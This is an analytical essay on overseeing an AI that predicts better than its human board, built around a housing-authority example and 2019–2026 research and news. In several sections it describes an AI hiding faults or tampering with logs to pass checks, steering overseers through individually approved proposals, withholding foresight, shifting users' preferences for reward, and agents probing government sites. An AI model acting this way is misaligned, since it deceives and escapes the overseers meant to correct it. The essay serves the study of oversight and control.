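Standards can also change because the AI and its overseers learn from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this could fix a whole population's beliefs in place. A language model learns opinions from people and repeats them to its users. The users treat this as independent support, so they count the same evidence again and become more confident. The model then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

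In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and consults the AI, which pools everyone's opinions. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If *m* is the number of people, the group locks into a confident false belief when

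*m* × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Otherwise, everyone's private observations eventually lead the group to the truth. For a board of eight, weights of 0.3 give a safe value of 0.72, but weights of 0.4 give an unsafe 1.28. With 100 people, any weights above 0.1 are unsafe. The result assumes that nobody realises the AI's opinion is partly their own, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge counteract the effect.

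They then ran a simulation with 100 language-model agents that started with different opinions on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another language model that they treated as an expert but that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics tested, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. The agents received no outside evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is among people.

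Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in a year of real conversations with ChatGPT's models, drawn from a dataset of 837,989 conversations. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also checked whether the trend turned downward when an updated model replaced an older one, since the updated model would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, it did at all three updates, though other measures gave mixed results for one update. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

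These are weak signs of a feedback loop, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and a narrower range of topics doesn't mean that users' beliefs have converged. The mathematical point is more useful to an overseer. Standard training treats human ratings as if the AI had not influenced them, and that assumption becomes less accurate the longer the board works with the same AI. Members could write down their ratings before reading the AI's arguments, which would preserve at least one opinion that those arguments hadn't shaped.

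### Handing over decisions

Some AI researchers think a whole society could drift into lock-in this way. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI systems do more of the work, measurable goals increasingly take priority over what people really care about, and the figures may look good throughout.

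In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to reverse this. In his scenario, people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems together are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to go back. Only the second reason assumes that the systems would resist. The first resembles the case of the city that has run out of housing officers.

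Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate them and listen to them. If it gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies and most of its work from AI systems, that reason weakens. Citizens then have less to bargain with, even if elections continue. The argument does not depend on AI systems resisting or seeking power.

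Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have reason to follow it. Losses of human control also reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer in absolute terms, so an overseer who judges each step by living standards could approve all of them.

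The researcher John Schulman raises a similar concern in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Even if AI systems do what people intend, those that run companies faster and more cheaply than people will gain more and more authority. Schulman suggests a "leash", where the AI itself asks for human approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its drawbacks and benefits, and the AI might quiz them to check.

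Schulman calls the idea deeply flawed. There would be strong pressure to remove the leash because it slows everything down, and regulators might keep AI out of jobs it ought to do. A leash on individual actions also doesn't limit the larger trend. The board could pass a quiz on every letting and still raise the threshold for a "consequential" action a little each year, until almost nothing needed its approval. Of all the steps, these changes to the threshold most need a fixed limit.

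### Have people escaped lock-in before?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it. When technology threatens people's livelihoods, they organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Countries also respond differently, so there is no reason to expect the same slide everywhere at once. Jedlička thinks open conflict is more likely than quiet surrender.

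Societies have also made the kind of switch that Arthur's model suggests is difficult. Arthur's 1983 paper uses the side of the road people drive on as an example of lock-in, since no driver gains by switching alone. Yet Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on one morning in September 1967. American railways once used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, as Jedlička notes, and eventually adopted a standard one. In 1886 the southern railways moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track over about two days.

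These cases show that lock-in through increasing returns can be undone when an authority gets everyone to switch together. A law got Swedish drivers to switch to driving on the right, which small subsidies to individual drivers would not have done. But Sweden still had a government that could pass such a law and drivers who could learn to keep right. The examples are less reassuring about a society that has lost the relevant skills, or whose government no longer depends on its citizens.

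Kulveit and colleagues would say the same about protest. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI labour makes strikers easier to replace. A defender of Jedlička's view can answer that people often resist early, while they still have that leverage, and that countries which keep their human institutions could help others restore theirs. Much depends on whether people resist before they are completely dependent on AI. Past technologies are a poor guide to this because none of them could replace people in nearly every kind of work. Neither paper has data that could settle the question.

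Another objection is that people want some lock-in. Tenants value a secure home because the board can't take it back next month, and everyone benefits from driving on the same side of the road. The board's stopping rule would be worthless if members could drop it as easily as they adopted it. So the board has to decide which hard-to-leave commitments it wants, ideally while it can still refuse them, rather than try to avoid them all.

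## What happens when the AI predicts better than its overseers?

Lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. An AI that predicts better than its overseers could also cause it deliberately, or steer them toward another outcome they would not have chosen, while they approve every step. Overseers can veto particular steps, but the AI still has a great deal of choice about where the approved steps lead.

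Suppose the housing AI can make any of ten proposals each month for ten months, and the board would pass three of the ten each time. There are ten billion possible sequences of proposals, and the number in which the board would approve every step is

3¹⁰ = 59,049

The board's veto excludes more than 99.999% of the sequences, but the AI chooses which of the remaining 59,049 the board sees. If one in a thousand of these leads to the closing of a school that the board wants to keep, an AI that picks acceptable proposals at random has a 0.1% chance of closing it. An AI that can foresee the closure can pick one of the about 59 sequences that lead to it, or avoid them all.

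This overstates the AI's control, because no AI could foresee ten months of housing policy exactly. The board can also regain some control by asking for all three acceptable proposals each month and choosing one itself. The AI would then have to write three proposals that all led to the outcome it was steering toward, which is much harder.

### Seeing one month ahead

A board can have a good reason for approving each step and still regret the result. Suppose it rates the condition of a damp block of flats from 0 to 10, and the current rating is 5. The board can predict the rating one month ahead, and it approves any proposal that is better than doing nothing.

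- **Month 1.** The AI could propose repairing the block around the families (rating 6) or moving them to new flats (7). The board would pass either. The AI proposes the move.
- **Month 2.** The AI proposes letting the empty flats on short leases to people from hostels (8). The board agrees.
- **Month 3.** The boiler fails, and the repair grant covers only blocks with permanent tenants. The board can leave people in an unheated building (1) or rehouse them and demolish it (2). It approves the demolition.

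If the board had repaired the block first, the ratings would have been 6, 7 and 9. The board made its mistake in the first month, when the worse path looked better. An AI that predicted no better than the board might have proposed the same steps by accident. An AI that knew the boiler was failing and had read the terms of the grant could have warned the board or kept quiet.

### Why would an AI use its advantage?

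An AI's predictive advantage over its overseers is dangerous only if the AI also has an aim that conflicts with theirs, or if its training rewards using the advantage against them. People don't generally fear weather forecasters for predicting storms better than the public does.

An AI can steer its overseers deliberately, by picking proposals that lead to an outcome it is pursuing, or it can learn to steer them through feedback, without such a plan. If the city retrains the AI each year on how satisfied the board was, training reinforces whatever behavior came before high satisfaction, including ways of presenting proposals that keep bad news from the board. An inspector who looked for a hidden plan might find none, even though the AI was steering the board.

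In a comment on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by Barak and Edelman, Paul Christiano described how learned steering could become deliberate. Suppose a company rewards an AI for code that seems to work well in the first hour after release. Some versions of the AI learn to hide faults or tamper with the logs. Weeks later, the company finds out and trains against those cases. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways the company won't catch later. Avoiding detection gives it a reason to think weeks ahead, even though its original reward covered only the first hour. Christiano roughly guessed that there was a 40% chance such tampering would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time.

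Edelman replied that some of the tampering would be discovered and would alarm the businesses paying for it. Christiano agreed that they would notice, but thought they would often just train away the visible problem, which teaches the AI to hide its tampering better.

Christiano also warned against penalising individual steps that people dislike while still rewarding the final result, because this would probably teach the AI to disguise its scheme. A housing board could easily make this mistake by refusing suspicious proposals while rewarding the AI for good annual figures. MONA removes the reward for later results, though the AI may have picked up aims from other training.

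### Changing what the overseer wants

An AI can also win approval by changing the standards its overseers use. Training usually treats people's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when the AI can change them.

In one example, an AI can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100. If doing nothing scores 0, an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. It will therefore change Bob's mind, even though he initially didn't want it to.

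The housing AI could have a similar incentive. Suppose the board rates its work 6 a month. The AI could spend five months arguing for standards that are easier to meet, which would annoy members and lower its rating to 4, but the new standards would then earn it 7 a month. The campaign would lower its total rating over one year from 72 to 69, but raise its total over two years from 144 to 153. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the AI can earn a higher average rating after the change than was possible before, training over a long enough period will reward making the change.

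Shortening the optimisation horizon prevents slow campaigns of this kind, but can encourage quick ones. An AI trained one step at a time will favour a misleading headline, because the headline gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Overseers could instead specify whose preferences the AI should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so and find a flaw in each.

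| Preferences the AI serves | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those they hold at the end | Rewards winning them over by any means |
| Those they held at the start | Can trap them in views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have held without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve their views, and can still reward bad influence |
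| Those they hold at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the AI unable to do much |
| Those they hold now, counting one step only | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the AI less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set they could come to hold, all of which must prefer the AI's plan to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The formal structure may not show whether a change in the board's views is bad. An AI that convinced the board that disabled applicants wait too long could produce the same pattern of ratings as one that talked members into ignoring those applicants. People have to judge whether the board changed its view for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI can make acceptable trade-offs, because people often help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count.

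### How persuasive is AI?

In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than expert humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 percentage points further than they did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, chatting with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and chatting with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

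The AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. A housing board could therefore weaken the AI's influence by limiting it to a short written case, though that case would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater's.

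In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies how AI affects society, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but people are bad at telling the two apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that the share of false claims people heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt lied to.

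In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for or against the theory, and could shift belief substantially in either direction. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increases in belief it had caused.

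All these people had agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved about 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued. One openly persuasive conversation moved support 21 points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, but a broader measure of attitudes also moved slightly.

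The covert campaign had few chances to make its argument. Four in ten of the people it targeted never encountered the subject, and most mentions were brief. But more exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. The targets also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

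This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change people's politics through passing remarks. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the effects seen in studies have carried over to the real world. The evidence is less reassuring about overseers, because a housing board reads the AI's case for a proposal in order to vote on it, which is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign. But board members know the subject better than most survey participants, argue with one another, and can wait before voting. Waiting might help, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

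Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, so they did not test an AI that had learned from years of votes which arguments work on particular people. And an AI that chooses among 59,049 acceptable sequences may not need to change anyone's mind.

### Does an unpredictable world protect people?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence gives an AI much advantage in long-range planning. Sophisticated methods forecast the weather a few days ahead much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends, until no method can beat the seasonal average. They argue that societies are similarly chaotic. An AI might be far better than any person at engineering but little better at choosing a company's strategy for the next decade.

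They also object to comparing an AI with unaided people, because people will have their own AI systems for short, checkable tasks such as writing software and simulating decisions. They think an AI with long-range aims would have no overwhelming advantage over people with that help.

As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If long-range decisions rewarded intelligence most, they argue, the executives should outscore the doctors. Christiano replied that running a company also takes experience and abilities that such tests don't measure, so the scores are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps. Edelman conceded that this might be the essay's weakest point.

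The general argument fits the evidence from Tetlock's forecasters, whose advantage over a simple rule in predicting border changes was smaller for forecasts 25 years ahead. It is a good reason to doubt any AI's claim to know what a city will look like in 2045. But in the example of the damp block, the AI needed to predict only three months ahead. A commenter on the essay made the same point about war, where predicting the weather one day further ahead than the enemy could have a major effect.

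An AI can also use a short-term advantage repeatedly. A chess program looks some moves ahead for a strong position, then does the same on its next turn, without calculating to the end of the game. The housing AI could likewise favour proposals that leave it with more tasks and better data in six months, without forecasting year ten. Another commenter noted that an AI with long-term aims could gather resources and power, which are useful for almost any aim, and that doing so takes no exceptional planning. Barak and Edelman's side replied that people assisted by AI could do this too, and that similar safeguards could restrain both, provided the AI was not much more capable than its human-run rivals.

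Unpredictability limits how far ahead an AI can plan, but overseers are safe only if that limit is shorter than the time they need to notice and correct a mistake. If the board's figures take six months to arrive, an AI that can predict six months ahead can foresee the result of each change before the board sees it.

### Asking the AI for its forecasts

The board could reduce the AI's advantage by making it share what it foresees. The board could require forecasts for each proposal and for the main alternatives the AI rejected, and ask what might make members regret the decision. In the case of the damp block, an honest answer would have included the boiler and the grant.

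The board can check forecasts about next month, but a good record on those doesn't prove that the AI is honest about later years. Suppose the board thinks the AI is equally likely to report its true forecasts always or only when someone will check them. Either kind of AI would report one-month forecasts honestly, so after 200 accurate ones the odds are still even.

Asking the AI for milestones helps. If it predicts that a letting policy will keep a school open for eight years, it should also predict how many five-year-olds will enrol next September. A missed milestone would cast doubt on the long forecast. The board could also investigate forecasts chosen at random, without telling the AI which ones. Neither check can expose a lie about an event that gives no earlier signs. And if Barak and Edelman are right, an AI's long-range forecast may be honest but no better than a guess.

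### Having other AIs criticise the proposal

A rival AI could look for what the first one left out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suggest training AI critics to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. They think this should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the facts and what the person will believe. The critic only needs to make the board unsure, because the board can then refuse the proposal or ask for a trial.

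This arrangement has to reward an AI more for revealing a real flaw than for inventing one or keeping quiet, but it doesn't require any AI to be honest by nature. The incentive may fail if the critic and the proposer are copies of the same model, or if each gets more reward when both stay silent. In the exchange with Barak and Edelman, Christiano compared the overseers to laypeople refereeing an argument between senior software engineers who care only about looking good that day. He doubted that a layperson could do this across a large gap in expertise, but he was still fairly optimistic that such a system could work somewhat beyond human ability.

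The persuasion studies suggest some rules for these debates. The proposer and the critic should have the same word limit, and someone should check a sample of each side's claims, because people respond to the number of claims. The critic should probably speak last, because corrections reversed false beliefs in the experiment by Costello and colleagues.

### Finding out what the AI knows

Researchers could try to read the answer from the AI's internal workings instead of relying on what it chooses to say. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond. The owners judge its plans by what a security camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows it still in place. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that it will be false. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses the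 AI's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out.
- A *human simulator* reports what a person looking at the camera would believe.

The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the camera fools people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes. For every training method they considered, Christiano and colleagues could describe a possible case in which it would produce the wrong kind of reporter.

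The housing board could face the same problem when it asks why satisfaction will rise under a new rule. A direct translator would answer that discouraged people will leave the list, while a human simulator would answer that applicants like the rule, because that is what the board would conclude from the monthly report.

Even a reliable reporter of this kind wouldn't reveal subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advert, decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips, and can't find anything wrong in how they reached that decision. The researchers tentatively propose considering all the other adverts the person might just as well have watched. If almost every other version of the person would reject the paperclip plan, the AI shouldn't treat the one exception as the person's true view.

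The board could try a crude version by giving its members different but accurate briefings on the same proposal. If only those who read the AI's preferred briefing approve, the wording probably persuaded them more than the proposal did. This test doesn't depend on the AI being honest about its intentions, but someone independent has to write or check the briefings.

### Leaving decisions to people later

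An AI might also not need to know what people will want in the distant future. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and let them decide later how to use these. The people deciding would need to stay well informed and free from manipulation. To stop the AI from simply making future people easy to please, Christiano and colleagues would have each possible future judged by people who don't live in it.

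Under this approach, the housing AI would help keep today's tenants healthy and preserve the records, land and trained officers that a later board would need to choose for itself. It wouldn't try to work out the ideal city of 2045, which would take more foresight. It is easier to predict that a city without housing officers will struggle to take back control of lettings than to predict what its residents will want.

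But some decisions can't wait. A family in a damp room needs a flat now, and the city can't both reserve a site for a school and build homes on it. The AI also has to recognise which questions people should decide. If it treats the definition of a "household" as a technical detail, it may decide who qualifies for a large flat without asking anyone.

Deferral also requires people to place a great deal of trust in the AI, because it would hold influence for them and have to hand it over when they asked. Christiano and colleagues expect the approach to work only if the AI answers honestly about the futures it predicts, which brings back the problem of the reporter. If the AI wrongly says that the board could still run lettings without it, members may not find out until they try. The city could test the AI's claim by taking lettings back from it for one month each year.

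## Can the rules an AI works under be corrected as evidence comes in?

If the city takes lettings back for a month and its officers can't cope, the board has to change what it allows the AI to do, because refusing the AI's next proposal won't help. The board can revise the AI's instructions, its permissions and the range of work the city gives it, much as it revises a points table. Each change affects thousands of later actions, so the board can review rules far less often than it would have to review lettings.

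### Writing the rules first and inspecting afterwards

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose a way to do this for AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve. Before the agent starts, the overseer writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

1. *Purposes.* What the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first when two conflict.
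2. *Boundaries.* Which actions, tools and data the agent may use.
3. *Considerations.* The values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.
4. *Referral conditions.* When it must hand a decision to a person, for example because the stakes are high or the case is unfamiliar.

The agent then acts without asking permission unless a referral condition applies. Afterwards the overseer compares the record of the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round.

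Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier booking. But students tend to ask at short notice, so it declines their requests more often than other people's. Suppose it declines 12 of 20 requests from students (60%) and 24 of 80 from everyone else (30%). No single refusal looks wrong, but a leader who cares about mentoring would object as soon as she saw the two rates together.

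She hadn't written mentoring into the agenda because she had never needed to spell it out. Reading the record shows her that she was already committed to it, and she can now have the secretary refer students' requests to her. Lindblom thought officials discover their values by choosing between policies, and inspecting the record helps her discover hers in a similar way. Inspection also reveals cases where the agent had to choose between considerations the agenda didn't rank, and it gives the people affected a chance to object.

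By then the students have lost a week of meetings. A referral condition could have prevented that, but only if the leader had thought of the pattern in advance. Baum and colleagues recommend inspecting at several intervals, from quick checks while the work is under way to longer reviews that involve the people the work affects.

They also distinguish four kinds of failure, each of which needs a different repair. The housing examples here are illustrations.

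| Failure | Housing example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't say how many disabled families may end up on one estate | The board |
| Translation | The board asks the AI to keep schools viable, and the software reduces this to a fixed quota of large flats | The supplier |
| Compliance | The AI lets an upstairs flat to a wheelchair user although the agenda forbids it | The supplier |
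| Inspection | Nobody reads the record, or nobody could | The board, or the supplier if the record is unreadable |

On their account, an overseer who has done everything properly must still explain any harm that falls within her role, though she may not deserve blame for it.

This argument is philosophical and has not been tested in a trial. It covers one person overseeing an agent, and Baum and colleagues say that extending it to an institution would take further work, so a housing board can't adopt it as it stands. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also hold that people should postpone using an agent if current technology can't meet the scheme's requirements. One requirement is that corrections reach the agent about as fast as inspections find faults, which won't happen if every revision needs full retraining.

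### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, shows how hard it is to correct an AI's rules as evidence comes in. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. By that account, growing capability prompted the revision more than any particular failure did.

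At least one new rule in OpenAI's Model Spec fits recent failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an instruction that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. Anthropic had disclosed months earlier that models told they were in a simulation had acted on real systems. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the new Spec much like the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

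OpenAI could publish the revision in a day, but changing its models takes longer. In *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026) relayed a Reuters report that current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that OpenAI was exploring new training methods. Until the models fully reflect the Spec, readers can learn from it what OpenAI wants but only roughly how the models behave.

OpenAI's pauses in training had clearer triggers and took effect much faster. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach a level of hacking ability that OpenAI had labelled "Critical" in advance. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, for the reason given in the title of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses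 Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

During the second pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it announced further safeguards, which the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 describes in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training now runs offline, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

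A developer can change its working rules within days of finding a problem. But the August measures evidently weren't enough, because OpenAI paused again five weeks later. Finding a problem can also take far longer than stopping it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light only after the Hugging Face incident. It warns that gaps in the European reporting duty could leave similar incidents unreported.

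In the formula for the loss from a mistake, *h* × (*d* + *r*) + *c*, a faster stop reduces only *r*, the time to reverse the mistake. If a fault goes unnoticed for 60 days, cutting the stopping time from an hour to 35 seconds shortens the harm by less than 0.1%.

### Limits agreed in advance

A pause after an incident corrects the rules only once something has gone wrong. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A measurement would trigger this requirement,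 so it could in principle apply before any harm occurred.

The suggested measurement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

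The objection matters because reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking without improving its text prediction, so the model would never reach the limit. The housing AI that penalises transfer requests exploits the same weakness. Several measures would be harder to game than one, and the laboratories would need a way to replace any measure that stopped working.

### The case for learning as one goes

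OpenAI has long defended releasing its systems gradually. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a series of increasingly capable releases lets developers learn from real use and gives society time to adapt.

The housing board could do the same by giving the AI 500 lettings in one district before handing over the rest. A fault that affects one letting in 50 would almost certainly appear in that trial. A fault that affects one in 2,000 would have a 78% chance of not occurring at all. If the board sees no faults, the highest fault rate it can't rule out with 95% confidence is the *p* that solves

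(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives about 0.6%, so in a city with 2,000 lettings a year, up to 12 households could still suffer annually. The board might accept that if it can find and rehouse them, but not if the fault is a missed gas leak.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. For this reason, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments should invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

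They also expect organisations to try an AI in minor roles before giving it important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make consequential decisions.

A follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), uses computer security as its main precedent. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded with better patches, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They say governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate for years, while restricting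 a few AI companies may take only an order from the executive.

Website owners know when their sites go down, which gave security engineers an advantage that other overseers may lack. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about social media. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty part, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation feeds do. The slow effects of a housing policy are more like those of social media.

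Part of their advice can't be fully reversed once followed. They cautiously favour open models, which anyone can download, while asking policymakers to be ready to change course. But a government that later tightens the rules can't recall a model from everyone who has a copy. They accept that such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so anyone deciding whether to allow open releases has to form some view of how likely such an AI is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, adds that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

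### What trial and error can miss

The 500-letting trial is informative only if someone would recognise a fault and the AI will behave later as it does now. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described how such assumptions fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022).

In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults and stop the software from reporting others. Say the program starts with 90 faults that produce messages and 10 that don't. If the developers fix 60 and silence 30, the dashboard shows no errors, but 40 faults remain. Wentworth argues that training an AI on human ratings has the same effect.

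The program does have 60 fewer faults, so the scheme isn't clearly a failure. Its value depends on how serious the hidden faults are, which the executive can no longer learn from the dashboard. Complaints that come straight from customers would still reveal some of these faults, as long as the developers can't suppress the complaints too.

An overseer may also not know what to ask. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing doesn't reveal the danger because nobody tries to make a bomb during a test. An AI adviser could raise the question, but the overseer might be unable to check the warning. If one adviser tells a medieval lord that a strange powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, a lord who has never seen gunpowder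 can't tell which is right.

Wentworth's list of failures also includes sudden jumps in ability, AIs that behave well in order to deceive, and slow harms such as those from leaded petrol. Wentworth quotes Christiano on a further problem, which arises with value-laden actions. A campaigner can learn by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because a message that manipulates Bob can produce the same vote and stated satisfaction as one that informs him.

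Wentworth concentrates on these cases because people will probably survive anyway if trial and error works. That is sensible advice about where to direct safety research, but it doesn't show how often trial and error fails, which a housing board needs to know when choosing a method.

### Is iteration doomed?

The AI researcher Max Harms replied in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms considers a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction, and asks whether careful developers could improve it step by step until it accepts correction reliably. Harms expects them to fail but denies that anyone can be sure of it. As rough guesses, Harms gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of ruining the attempt, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

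0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11%

Without the independence assumption, the chance of success could be anywhere from zero, if the dangers mostly strike different attempts, to 30%, if they tend to strike the same ones.

The two sides disagree mainly about what good behaviour reveals. Harms says an observer can learn what a beaver wants by playing it the sound of running water and watching it try to dam the loudspeaker. Beavers don't know they are being studied, but an AI might, so Harms suggests also testing AIs when they believe nobody is watching. A critic in the comments answers that training on behaviour rewards an AI for appearing to search its own thinking for problems, whether or not it does. The critic adds that people who measure something easy in place of what they care about are usually wrong about what the measurement shows. Fields with this problem, the critic says, make progress mainly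 where someone, such as a customer, can recognise a bad result.

Housing partly passes that test. Tenants know when a flat is damp, and an overseer can learn a lot by asking them. But nobody can compare living in the city under its current rules with living there under different ones.

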